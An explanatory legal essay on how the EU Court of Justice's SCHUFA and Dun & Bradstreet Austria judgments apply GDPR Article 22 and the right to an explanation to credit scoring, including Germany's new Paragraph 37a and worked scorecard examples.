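# Automated decisions before the EU Court of Justice: SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet Austria

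## The right against automated decisions and the two disputes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe it as a refinement of a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were small. They also see in the GDPR a clear preference for keeping humans involved in decisions. That preference is plainest in Article 22, which prohibits, with three exceptions, decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

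Two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, shape how this prohibition applies to companies that rate people for others. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court held that making a score is an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it set out what explanation the affected person can demand and how to weigh trade secrets against that demand. The cases began when one person was refused a loan in Germany and another was refused a mobile phone contract in Austria.

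### How a credit agency makes a score

A credit agency collects data on people's finances and sells scores to lenders, shops and telephone operators. A score is a computed probability that a person will behave in a certain way, here that they will pay what they owe. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's account of SCHUFA's business, the agency assigns a person to a group of others with comparable characteristics and assumes that it can predict the person's behaviour from how those others behaved.

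Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency has records of 10,000 past borrowers who each had two instalment loans, one credit card and the same address for six years, and that 9,600 of them repaid. A new applicant with that profile would get a score of about 96 percent. Real models combine characteristics statistically, so they do not need records of people with exactly the same profile, but they also draw inferences from how a group behaved. The score does not establish whether this applicant will repay, and someone who has never missed a payment can share a profile with many people who have. The German consumer federation vzbv accordingly classes credit scoring as statistical profiling in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person.

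SCHUFA is the largest credit agency in Germany. It holds data on about 68 million people and 6.4 million companies and, according to Hartmann (2026) in *Schufa*, receives roughly 340,000 enquiries a day from businesses. Kern, Stevens and colleagues (2023), in *Peeking Inside the Schufa Blackbox*, count about 10,000 partner companies in finance, insurance, telecommunications and retail, and note that landlords use the score to choose between tenants. According to vzbv, opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a credit check.

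SCHUFA has since replaced the scoring system that OQ, the claimant in the German case, complained about. Since 17 March 2026 it has used a new score, which it describes as a sum of points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. The company says that individuals and businesses now see the same score for the first time. The previous generation dated from 2016. According to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, people who asked for their own record under the old system received a "base score" in percent, while SCHUFA calculated separate scores for particular industries and updated them daily. In *Neuer Schufa-Score*, René Hesse (2026) puts the earlier number of criteria at around 100. He also cites an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA still runs other models alongside the new score, including one for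 mortgages.

The person, the agency and the lender each know something different. The person knows their own finances but has little idea what the agency has recorded. The agency holds the data, the list of factors and the weight of each factor. It gets part of its data from its contractual partners, as an information sheet from SCHUFA explains, so a company can both supply data and buy scores. The lender holds the application and can accept or refuse it, and often sets the interest rate by the score as well, but it generally does not have the calculation behind the score.

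In principle, the lender could treat the score as one piece of evidence among several. The data protection authority of another German state, LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), doubted that this happens much. It said that if an agency rates a customer as only moderately creditworthy, banks treat the rating as unquestionable fact and usually refuse the loan. The regulator gave no figures, but its account helps explain why people who are refused a loan tend to challenge the agency.

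### Article 22 and the right to information

Under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, people have a right to be spared decisions that rest on automated processing alone, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing here includes profiling. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Article 22 does not cover a decision by a bank employee who studies an application and reaches her own conclusion, even if she has seen the applicant's credit score.

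The Court of Justice of the EU reads this right as a prohibition in principle, although the wording sounds like a right that people must invoke themselves. A company can therefore breach it even if nobody objects.

There are three ways out of the prohibition:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how it processes personal data, and that answers for the processing under the GDPR.
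- **Law.** EU law or the law of a member state authorises the decision. The same law must also lay down suitable measures to protect the person.
- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide the safeguards itself. At a minimum, the person must be able to state their view, contest the decision, and have a human at the company step in. Even a decision that fits one of the exceptions may not be based on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in either case.

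People can't easily contest a decision without knowing how it was made, so the GDPR requires controllers to inform them about automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to do this without being asked, and Article 15(1)(h) gives people the right to ask. The controller must then confirm whether automated decision-making exists and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing for that person.

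The regulation does not define "meaningful". A list of factors might qualify, or the formula, or a paragraph in plain German about why the applicant was rejected. Recital 71 mentions a right to obtain an explanation of the decision, but the minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) do not include it. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding, so it was debatable whether companies had to explain individual results at all.

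Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic involved "at least in those cases" where a decision is covered by Article 22. A credit agency that supplies a score and leaves the decision to others can argue that it makes no such decision. It would still have to give people access to their data but, on that argument, not information about the logic.

These provisions still applied unchanged in late 2026. The European Commission had proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the EU institutions had not yet begun negotiating with each other. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the member states agreed on their own position only that October. Earlier in the year, the digital rights network EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus* that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped the Commission's proposal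 to weaken Article 22.

### Preliminary rulings and the case of OQ

Both women's cases reached the Court of Justice as references for a preliminary ruling, a procedure in which a national court pauses a dispute and asks the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the Austrian case, the national court, not the Court of Justice, then decides the dispute in line with the answer, which equally binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The national court also judges whether it needs an answer. The Court of Justice presumes that the questions are relevant and rejects them only in narrow circumstances, for instance when the problem is hypothetical.

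The German case concerns a woman called OQ in the court papers. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. According to the EU Court of Justice's summary of the facts, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose which elements it had used in the calculation and how much weight each had, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sends information to its contractual partners, who make the decisions about contracts. This was also a legal position, because Article 22 does not apply to a company that makes no decisions.

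On 18 October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the German state whose authority supervises SCHUFA, and asked for an order granting her access and erasure. The commissioner rejected the complaint on 3 June 2020, saying that nobody had established a breach of Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the German rule on scoring. Under that paragraph a business may use a score in deciding on a contract only if, among other things, the data behind it are demonstrably relevant according to a scientifically recognised statistical method and are not exclusively address data.

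OQ challenged the rejection before the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, so the defendant was the state of Hesse, and SCHUFA took part as an intervener. On 1 October 2021 the court stayed the case and referred two questions. It first asked whether producing a score automatically is itself an Article 22 decision when a third party draws strongly on the score to decide whether to conclude, carry out or end a contract. If not, it asked whether EU law allows Germany to impose extra conditions on the use of scores, as Paragraph 31 does.

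SCHUFA tried to have the reference thrown out. It argued that the Wiesbaden court could not review the substance of the commissioner's decision, only whether the commissioner had dealt with the complaint properly. It also argued that the questions no longer mattered to the dispute, since it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the score. The Court of Justice rejected both objections and gave judgment on 7 December 2023. The Wiesbaden court had still not decided OQ's case in February 2024, according to a presentation by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024).

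### The case of CK

The Austrian dispute involved a smaller sum and had already produced a final judgment before it reached the Court of Justice. A mobile telephone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a woman known as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment in which Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, had found her not creditworthy enough.

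CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order before the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, the company had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". This information was too limited to show whether her age or her address had lowered her score, or by how much.

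On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. It found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed Article 15(1)(h) by failing to provide meaningful information or, at least, failing to adequately explain why it could not. The decision became final and enforceable.

The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcement, and it refused CK's request. The reference order of the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, Vienna's administrative court, dates the refusal to 13 January 2020. The city found that Dun & Bradstreet had sufficiently met its duty to inform her, although the company had supplied nothing new since the Federal Administrative Court found its information insufficient.

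CK sued again, this time to have her judgment enforced, and the Vienna court faced a practical problem: it could not compel the company to act without specifying what the company had to do. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the specific value that CK received for each factor;
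- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the age bands.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over a list of other people's scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, all calculated by the same rule.

CK had good reason to want to check the company's information. What she had received, including her score, showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to her being turned away as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the company's information did not match the facts. It reasoned that if Article 15(1)(h) gave people no means of verifying what a controller tells them, a controller could tell them something false.

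On 11 February 2022 it referred a long set of questions to the Court of Justice. It asked how detailed information must be to count as meaningful, and whether the information must allow the person to test its accuracy. It also asked what should happen when that test would expose trade secrets or third parties' data, and whether a company might then show the material only to a court or authority. A final question concerned an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denies access when access would compromise a trade secret.

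On 8 December 2022 the President of the Court of Justice suspended the Austrian case until the judgment in the German case, SCHUFA. The Court's registry then sent that judgment to the referring court in Vienna and asked whether it still wanted an answer to its questions. The Vienna court replied in January 2024 that it did, because SCHUFA had not addressed them, and the case resumed on 14 February 2024.

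## When a credit score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU answered only the first of the Wiesbaden court's two questions in SCHUFA, the judgment the Austrian case had been waiting for. Because it held that scoring can itself be an automated decision, it did not need to rule on whether Germany could set extra conditions. The Court had never interpreted Article 22 before, as Nathan Genicot pointed out a week later in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court's reasoning follows the opinion Advocate General Priit Pikamäe delivered on 16 March 2023. An Advocate General advises the Court on how to decide a case, but the judges are free to disagree.

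### The three conditions

The Court held that Article 22(1) applies only when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice of the EU read the word broadly because Article 22 also covers acts that have no legal effects but affect a person similarly significantly, and because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It agreed with Advocate General Pikamäe that many kinds of act can qualify, and found that the result of a creditworthiness calculation is one of them.

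The Court dealt with the second condition in one paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling as the GDPR defines it, and the Wiesbaden court had asked specifically about automatic scoring. The Court therefore considered whether the agency's scoring was automated, not whether the lender's process was, so a bank clerk's signature on the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22.

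For the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of lending. In its question, that court had already assumed that a third party "draws strongly" on the score. It had also found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded from this that the score affects the person at least significantly. It did not check the finding, because establishing facts is the national court's job. The finding concerns banks in general, and the judgment contains nothing on how OQ's lender used her score, which was 85.96 percent according to Genicot.

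Genicot also finds the order of the argument odd. The parties' real dispute was over whether SCHUFA decides anything, which belongs under the first condition, but the Court dealt with it under the third, by asking how much the score influences the lender. As a result, the Court's broad definition of "decision" excludes very little, and whether a score counts as one depends almost entirely on what the lender does with it.

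One objection to treating a credit score as a decision comes from the wording of Article 22. It refers to a decision based on automated processing, "including profiling", which suggests that the profile comes first and somebody then uses it to decide. On that reading, SCHUFA makes the profile and the bank makes the decision. The Court's main reply was that this reading would leave people without protection.

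### The gap between the agency and the lender

If a bank calculates its own scores and rejects people automatically, the same company holds the calculation, makes the decision and must explain it. When a credit agency supplies the score, the agency holds the calculation and the bank issues the refusal. If the score were only a preparatory step and the refusal the only decision, the person could not demand information about the logic from the agency under Article 15(1)(h), because the agency would have made no decision. The bank might have to provide that information, but it generally does not have it. The Court of Justice of the EU took this point from Advocate General Pikamäe, and the Wiesbaden court had raised it before him.

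Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, likewise concludes that people cannot use their safeguards effectively while the scoring remains opaque. This supports requiring somebody to explain the score more clearly than it supports treating the score as a decision. A court could instead have required lenders to obtain the information from the agency, or read the words "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h) as extending the duty to influential profiling that falls short of a decision. But either solution would have addressed only the lack of information. The Court was also concerned that agencies would escape the prohibition on automated decisions, the limits on sensitive data and the right to human intervention, even though their scores largely determine the outcome.

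### One score and three lenders

The Court used two phrases to describe how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. In the Court's reasoning, the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit, while in the formal ruling the lender "draws strongly" on it. The phrases differ slightly in meaning, since a score that supplies 40 percent of the points in a lender's own assessment arguably influences the result strongly without determining it. The Court set no threshold for either.

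In a hypothetical case, an agency gives an applicant a score of 86 percent and sells it to three lenders. In the past year, each lender received 1,000 applications from people with scores below 90 percent.

| Lender | Use of the score | Refusals out of 1,000 | Is the score a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software rejects everyone below 90 percent | 1,000 | Yes |
| B | A clerk reviews each file but almost never departs from the score | 985 | Very probably |
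| C | A clerk weighs the score with income, rent, savings and existing debts | 600 | Probably not |

Lender A's case is clear: the score counts as a decision, and so does the lender's own automated refusal. Lender B's figures fit the phrase "in almost all cases". The agency's score therefore falls under Article 22 even if B's clerk genuinely examines the files, though B's own refusal may then fall outside it.

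Lender C is harder to classify than the table suggests. It refuses most people with low scores, but many of them also have low incomes or heavy debts, and a clerk who never saw the score would refuse many of them too. So the refusal rate alone cannot show how much the score mattered. A better test would be whether the lender's decision changes when the score changes and the rest of the file stays the same. The Court did not require this comparison, and it did not settle who has to prove that a lender relied on the score.

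The result is strange for the agency. It sent the same score to A, B and C, yet it made a decision about the applicant at A and B and probably none at C. If C later introduces an automatic cut-off, the agency's legal position changes even though the agency does nothing differently.

Genicot's comment centres on this objection. The same score could be a decision for one bank and not for another, and the agency would need to know which in advance, because Articles 13 and 14 require it to inform people before the lender has acted. He credits the point about timing to Binns and Veale. He adds that agencies cannot foresee every use, since employers and insurers also consult scores. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. Under that act, agencies must disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, with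 the key factors that lowered them, no matter how anyone later uses them.

The Court's own argument about a gap in legal protection supports him. Whether lender A or lender C refuses an applicant, the lender cannot explain the score and the agency can say it decided nothing. But the American rule is a duty to disclose, not a prohibition. Calling every score a decision would apply all of Article 22 even to scores that a lender bought and then ignored.

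Genicot nevertheless welcomed the judgment, because it gives Article 22 real effect and because in practice the score very often is the decision. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, explains that before the judgment companies had assumed Article 22 did not apply as long as a human took the last step, even if that person relied heavily on an automatic score. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* also includes the interpretation that the score must play a determining role but need not be the only factor. The best defence of the Court's approach is that without it a company could avoid the rules by having someone click "confirm".

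Noguera goes further than the judgment when she writes that a bank employee took the final decision in OQ's case, which the Court never stated, and when she concludes that scoring for third parties now falls under Article 22, without repeating the condition about reliance. The Court left open whether the lender's own refusal is an automated decision. Noguera also expects the reasoning to spread to insurance, housing, health and employment, which is more plausible because the gap argument is not specific to credit. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, by contrast stresses that the case concerned only external scoring by credit agencies.

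### When scoring is lawful

Once a score counts as a decision, the GDPR prohibits making it unless one of three exceptions applies. The Court discussed only the exception for national law in any detail, because the Wiesbaden court had asked about it. The other two, contractual necessity and explicit consent, fit credit agencies badly. An agency has no contract with the people it rates, and a lender that could have a clerk assess the application will struggle to show that an automatic decision is necessary. Consent is possible but must be freely given, and someone who needs a flat or a loan may have little choice.

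The Court of Justice of the EU said that a national law permitting automated decisions must protect the person by requiring appropriate statistical methods, measures against errors and discrimination, and secure handling of the data. The law must also include the minimum safeguards that apply under the other two exceptions. The processing must also respect the GDPR's general principles in Article 5 and have a legal basis under Article 6, which lists the permitted grounds for using personal data.

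Paragraph 31 was the only German provision that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was adequate. It regulated the use of scores but not their creation, which was now the relevant decision, and it contained no right to human intervention. Even if scoring were not a decision, Paragraph 31 would exceed Germany's powers, because the GDPR would then not allow member states to regulate scoring. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Paragraph 31 was compatible with EU law, but said that if it was not, SCHUFA was acting without a legal basis and automatically breaching the prohibition.

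The Court then limited what any replacement could do. Credit agencies usually rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing for a legitimate interest unless the person's own interests outweigh it. Member states may not add their own rules to this ground or to the Article 6 grounds of consent and contract, and they may not fix the outcome of the balancing in advance. In a companion judgment of the same day, which MediaLaws also summarises, the Court held that agencies may not store data on discharged debts for longer than the public insolvency register does. It left the German court to assess storage during the period when the register still holds the data.

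The ban on fixing the balance in advance protects companies as well as consumers. The Court cited *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment in which it found a German rule too strict because it left website operators almost no room to argue that they needed to keep visitors' data. A law that forbids agencies outright to use a certain type of data can be too strict for the same reason.

### Paragraph 37a

The German government proposed a replacement in February 2024, but the draft lapsed when the parliamentary term ended, as Blasek recounts. The next coalition added a revised version to a bill on consumer credit. The Bundestag passed it on 17 April 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). The Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's law gazette, published it on 18 May. The law deletes Paragraph 31 and inserts a new Paragraph 37a. Its start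 date was set for 20 November 2026 to give companies time to adapt.

Unlike its predecessor, Paragraph 37a covers both creating and using scores, and it is an express exception to Article 22. The exception comes with conditions:

- The score may not draw on sensitive data, age, sex, name, address, social network data or payments into and out of bank accounts.
- It may not concern a minor.
- The data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and nobody may use the resulting score for another purpose.
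- Agencies may count an unpaid debt only in certain cases, for instance if a court has confirmed it or if the debtor has not disputed it after two written reminders.

Paragraph 31 had banned only scores that rested exclusively on address data. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the legal affairs committee justified the complete ban on the grounds that addresses carry a risk of discrimination and that the word "exclusively" had made the old rule easy to evade. SCHUFA was less exposed to the ban than some competitors because its new score no longer uses age or address, as Blasek notes.

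People can also ask whoever creates the score which data went into it, which criteria weighed most and who received it. They can contest a decision based on it, state their view and have a human decide. The committee expected about 20,000 such challenges a year and budgeted 15 minutes for each, including fetching the data and writing the reply. That leaves little time to reassess someone's finances.

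Industry objected mainly to the ban on using certain data. Bitkom, commenting on the draft in February 2026, argued that fraudsters use certain addresses, such as large housing blocks, far more often than others, and that age and sex can help expose a stolen identity. It wanted to keep the old rule on addresses and argued that excluding statistically relevant data makes scores worse. It also argued that a national legislature has no power to impose extra conditions on particular types of data. The credit agency CRIF had already called parts of the earlier draft contrary to EU law in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024).

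Parliament kept the ban on address data but addressed some of these concerns. The Bundestag committee explained that fraud prevention, including automatic address checks in online shops, falls outside Paragraph 37a. Bitkom had also complained that companies could not reuse the data behind a score for other purposes. In the final text, that restriction applies only to the score itself.

Whether the bans survive a challenge under EU law depends on how courts read them. The committee described them as conditions of the new exception and stressed that Paragraph 37a is not a legal basis for processing data, so companies must still find one in Article 6. On this reading, a company that wants to use addresses can try to rely on consent instead. The right-wing AfD party, which voted against the bill, predicted that consumers would agree to the use of the excluded data to get better terms. But the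 provision also states that scores "may only" be created or used under these conditions, which suggests that the bans apply to everyone. That reading would protect consumers better but would be harder to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, because Germany would be adding its own rules to Article 6.

Consumer groups wanted more certainty about when the protection applies. vzbv's *Bonitäts-Scoring fair und transparent gestalten* (2024) called for a legal presumption that the protective rules apply, so that people would not have to argue about how strongly a lender relied on a score. Verbraucherzentrale Bayern's *Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2024) asked for scoring to be transparent and for the right of access not to be weakened. The final text contains no general presumption, but the duty to explain a score on request, as worded, applies to anyone who creates scores for contract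 decisions, however much weight the lender gives them.

The same law also lets a borrower demand an explanation and a human review if a credit check for an ordinary consumer loan involves automated processing. This right applies even when the processing is not the sole basis of the decision, so in Germany the applicant at lender C now has it too. A lender that refuses a loan because of an agency's information must immediately tell the applicant this, what the agency reported and which categories of data it considered. These rules do not cover tenancies or ordinary mobile phone contracts, where people still depend on Paragraph 37a and the GDPR.

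### The proposal to reword Article 22

The Court of Justice returned to automated decisions in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but that case concerned the explanation a person can demand. The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 itself as part of the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The proposal would rewrite the prohibition as a list of permitted cases and let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

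The member states' first compromise draft had left this change out. They settled their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

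Even the Commission's version would not redefine "decision", so the "draws strongly" test would remain. Lenders that reject applicants automatically would benefit most, since they would no longer have to show that a human could not make the decision. A credit agency would gain less, because it would still have no contract with the person it rates.

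## What must be explained and what may stay secret

An agency whose score counts as a decision has to explain that score, but the SCHUFA judgment left open how fully. Advocate General Pikamäe thought, in his opinion in that case, *Conclusions AG* (2023), that the agency should explain its method in sufficient detail and give the reasons for the particular result, which generally meant naming the factors and their overall weight. The judges did not address the question because the Wiesbaden court had not asked it. The Court had to decide it in CK's case. Advocate General Richard de la Tour largely agreed with Pikamäe in his opinion of 12 September 2024, and the judgment followed on 27 February 2025.

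### From "meaningful information" to a right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the EU started with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between languages. The words for "meaningful" suggest useful information in Dutch and Portuguese, relevant information in Romanian, and important information in Spanish and Polish. The English and German words can mean either that the information is understandable or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, and did the same with the versions of "logic involved". The Czech text refers to procedure and the Polish text to principles, and the Court's standard includes both words.

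The Court then turned to Article 12, which requires controllers to give people information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. This duty protects people from answers they can't understand, but it also limits how much technical detail they can demand.

The Court relied mainly on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). People need to know the reasons for an automated decision to exercise their right to contest it, so the Court concluded that the provision gives them "a genuine right to an explanation", a phrase it took from Richard de la Tour. The explanation has to cover both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

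That ended a long academic dispute. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, recounts that scholars had traced a right to an explanation to four provisions of the GDPR and to recital 71. They had also disagreed about whether it covered individual results or only the general functioning of a system. The Court based its argument on the right to contest a decision, which the legislature did include in Article 22(3), although a sceptic could still object that it may have left explanations out on purpose.

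### The standard

The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. A general account of how the company usually calculates scores is therefore not enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, how it used them.

A company cannot just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise or intelligible. It also cannot say that its system is too complicated to explain, so it has no easy way to comply if nobody can describe its model in plain words.

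### One scorecard and three answers

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency rates people who want a mobile phone contract. It gives each applicant a value from 0 to 100 for each of four factors, and the score is the average. The phone company refuses anyone who scores below 60. One applicant is 27 and has no unpaid debts. Two years ago she moved to a district where many residents pay their bills late.

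| Factor | Values | Her data | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 25: 20; 25 to 29: 40; 30 to 44: 70; 45 or over: 90 | 27 | 40 |
| Payment record of the district | poor: 20; average: 60; good: 90 | poor | 20 |
| Time at current address | under 1 year: 20; 1 to 3 years: 50; over 3 years: 90 | 2 years | 50 |
| Her own payment record | open debt: 0; settled debt: 60; no debt: 100 | no debt | 100 |

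Her score is (40 + 20 + 50 + 100) / 4 = 52.5, so the operator turns her down. She asks the agency why.

The agency could send her only the formula, S = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4, and the rule that she is refused if S is below 60. This is correct, but without the table she can't tell what the symbols stand for.

It could also write that the applicant's age, district, time at the address and payment record had equal weight, which is the kind of answer CK received. This would be true and easy to read, but it would not show how much each factor lowered the applicant's score. Compared with the best possible values, she lost 17.5 points for her district, 12.5 for her age and 10 for her short time at the address, but none for her payment record. Górski (2026) makes the same point about overall weights in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*: a model may give income half the weight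 in general, although credit history decided a particular case. Pikamäe's list of factors and weights would therefore not be enough without the reasons for the individual result, which he also wanted.

A better answer gives a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the result would have differed if the person's data had been different. The agency could write: "You scored 52.5 and needed 60. You would have scored 62.5 if you had lived at your address for more than three years, or if your district had an average payment record. If you had been 30, you would have scored 60." If the applicant has in fact lived there for four years, she can then have the entry corrected. She can also object that her neighbours' late payments reveal little about her.

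According to paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The Court offered this as one possible way to meet the standard and left the choice to the national court. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen and *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) go further than the Court and list the effects of changed data among the things a company must tell people.

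### What became of the expert's list

Under the Vienna expert's list, the applicant in the example would receive the formula and the whole table, so she could recalculate her score. He also wanted at least 25 comparable profiles of other people disclosed, without anonymisation, so that the score could be checked.

| What the expert wanted | What the Court did with it |
|---|---|
| The personal data used | CK must be able to understand which data the company used. Her right to see the data and check them comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from point (h). |
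| The formula | A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and the company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. |
| Her value for each factor | Left open |
| The intervals | Left open |
| Other people's profiles | If the company considers them protected, they go to the authority or court, which decides what CK may see. |

The Court objects to formulas because they are hard to understand, but this objection hardly applies to a scorecard with four factors. For such a scorecard, the formula and the table together would arguably be the best explanation available. Richard de la Tour told the Court that companies may voluntarily disclose technical details if they also explain them. He also thought that a proper explanation should describe how the company weighted its criteria, but the judgment does not mention weighting as a requirement.

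The Court departed further from Richard de la Tour's advice on verification. The Vienna court had worried about false explanations, and he answered that the information must let the person check that the method and criteria really led to the result. Before the judgment, AlgoSoc argued that an explanation short enough for a layperson may be too thin to verify, especially when the model is complex. Richard de la Tour had suggested anonymised examples of other cases, but AlgoSoc doubted that these could prove anything about the person's own result.

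The Court dealt directly with the contradiction in CK's file rather than adopting his test. If Dun & Bradstreet had never given her the profile it made for the telephone operator, she could demand it under her ordinary right of access. If that profile differed from the very good score she had received, the company had to explain the difference. This helps CK, who already had evidence that something was wrong. The judgment is less helpful to someone who receives a plausible but false explanation, because it grants no general right to the material needed to recalculate a score.

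### Where counterfactuals mislead

The applicant in the example might take the agency's letter as advice and move to a district with an average payment record. Her value for the district would rise from 20 to 60, but her time at the address would restart at zero, and her value for it would fall from 50 to 20. Her new score would be 55, and the operator would refuse her again. The letter was accurate only if everything else stayed the same.

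*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account and tells her that she needs 14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that having more than 14,000 would also be fine and that being 34 by then will not matter. With a simple model, she would probably be right. But in some widely used types of model, the line between approval and refusal is so irregular that a little more money or a slightly higher age can turn an approval back into a refusal. She cannot tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank uses.

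A year earlier, the group had given this a mathematical form in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the decision rules the model could plausibly be following. They proved that a counterfactual is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, which roughly means any smooth one. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each factor, is not informative if the model could be any decision tree.

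These proofs concern people who see only the explanation. The company has the model and can test how far a counterfactual holds, so the proofs do not make complex credit models impossible to explain. The 2026 paper proposes that companies run such tests and print the results on an "explanation card". The sample card, based on a model trained on German credit data from before the euro, advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice still holds if she saves more, but not if she opens a current account, and that a new job or more dependants could also change the outcome. The Court did not ask for such warnings, but it is hard to see how a person can understand the principles "actually applied" if the explanation leads them to a wrong conclusion about what would have happened.

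Companies can also choose which counterfactual to give, since paragraph 62 does not specify which ones they must include. The agency in the example could mention only the time at the address. That would be true and practical, since the applicant just has to wait, but it would conceal that she would have been accepted at 30, the fact she would most need for an age discrimination complaint. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, notes that the usual methods for generating counterfactuals are meant to show people how to get a different outcome, not to check whether the model is fair. The Court based the right to an explanation on the right to contest a decision, so a letter that only offers helpful advice arguably does not serve that purpose.

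In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision that current software can produce, including SHAP values and a type of counterfactual. The experts found them hard to understand and thought they lacked information, and the researchers could not identify a single method that complied with the GDPR. The study was small, with nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, but its participants worked on AI and law, and most loan applicants would presumably find the explanations harder to understand.

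Górski concludes that consumers need a justification more than a technical explanation. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe her brain activity, and a bank that relies on a score should do the same. Such a justification would be easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but it need not reflect how the model reached its result, even if it is persuasive. Górski stresses that people reach decisions in one way and justify them in another. The Court, however, requires an explanation of the principles actually applied. A bank could meet both demands by giving reasons in ordinary language and making sure that they match the model, which is much easier if the model is simple. AlgoSoc expected that a strict verification test might push companies towards simpler models for important decisions. The Court's milder standard gives them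 a weaker incentive to do so.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

EU law protects business information as a trade secret if the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The agency's table of values could well qualify, because a competitor could copy it without collecting years of payment data. According to the Vienna court, Austria's Supreme Court already treats profiling algorithms as trade secrets.

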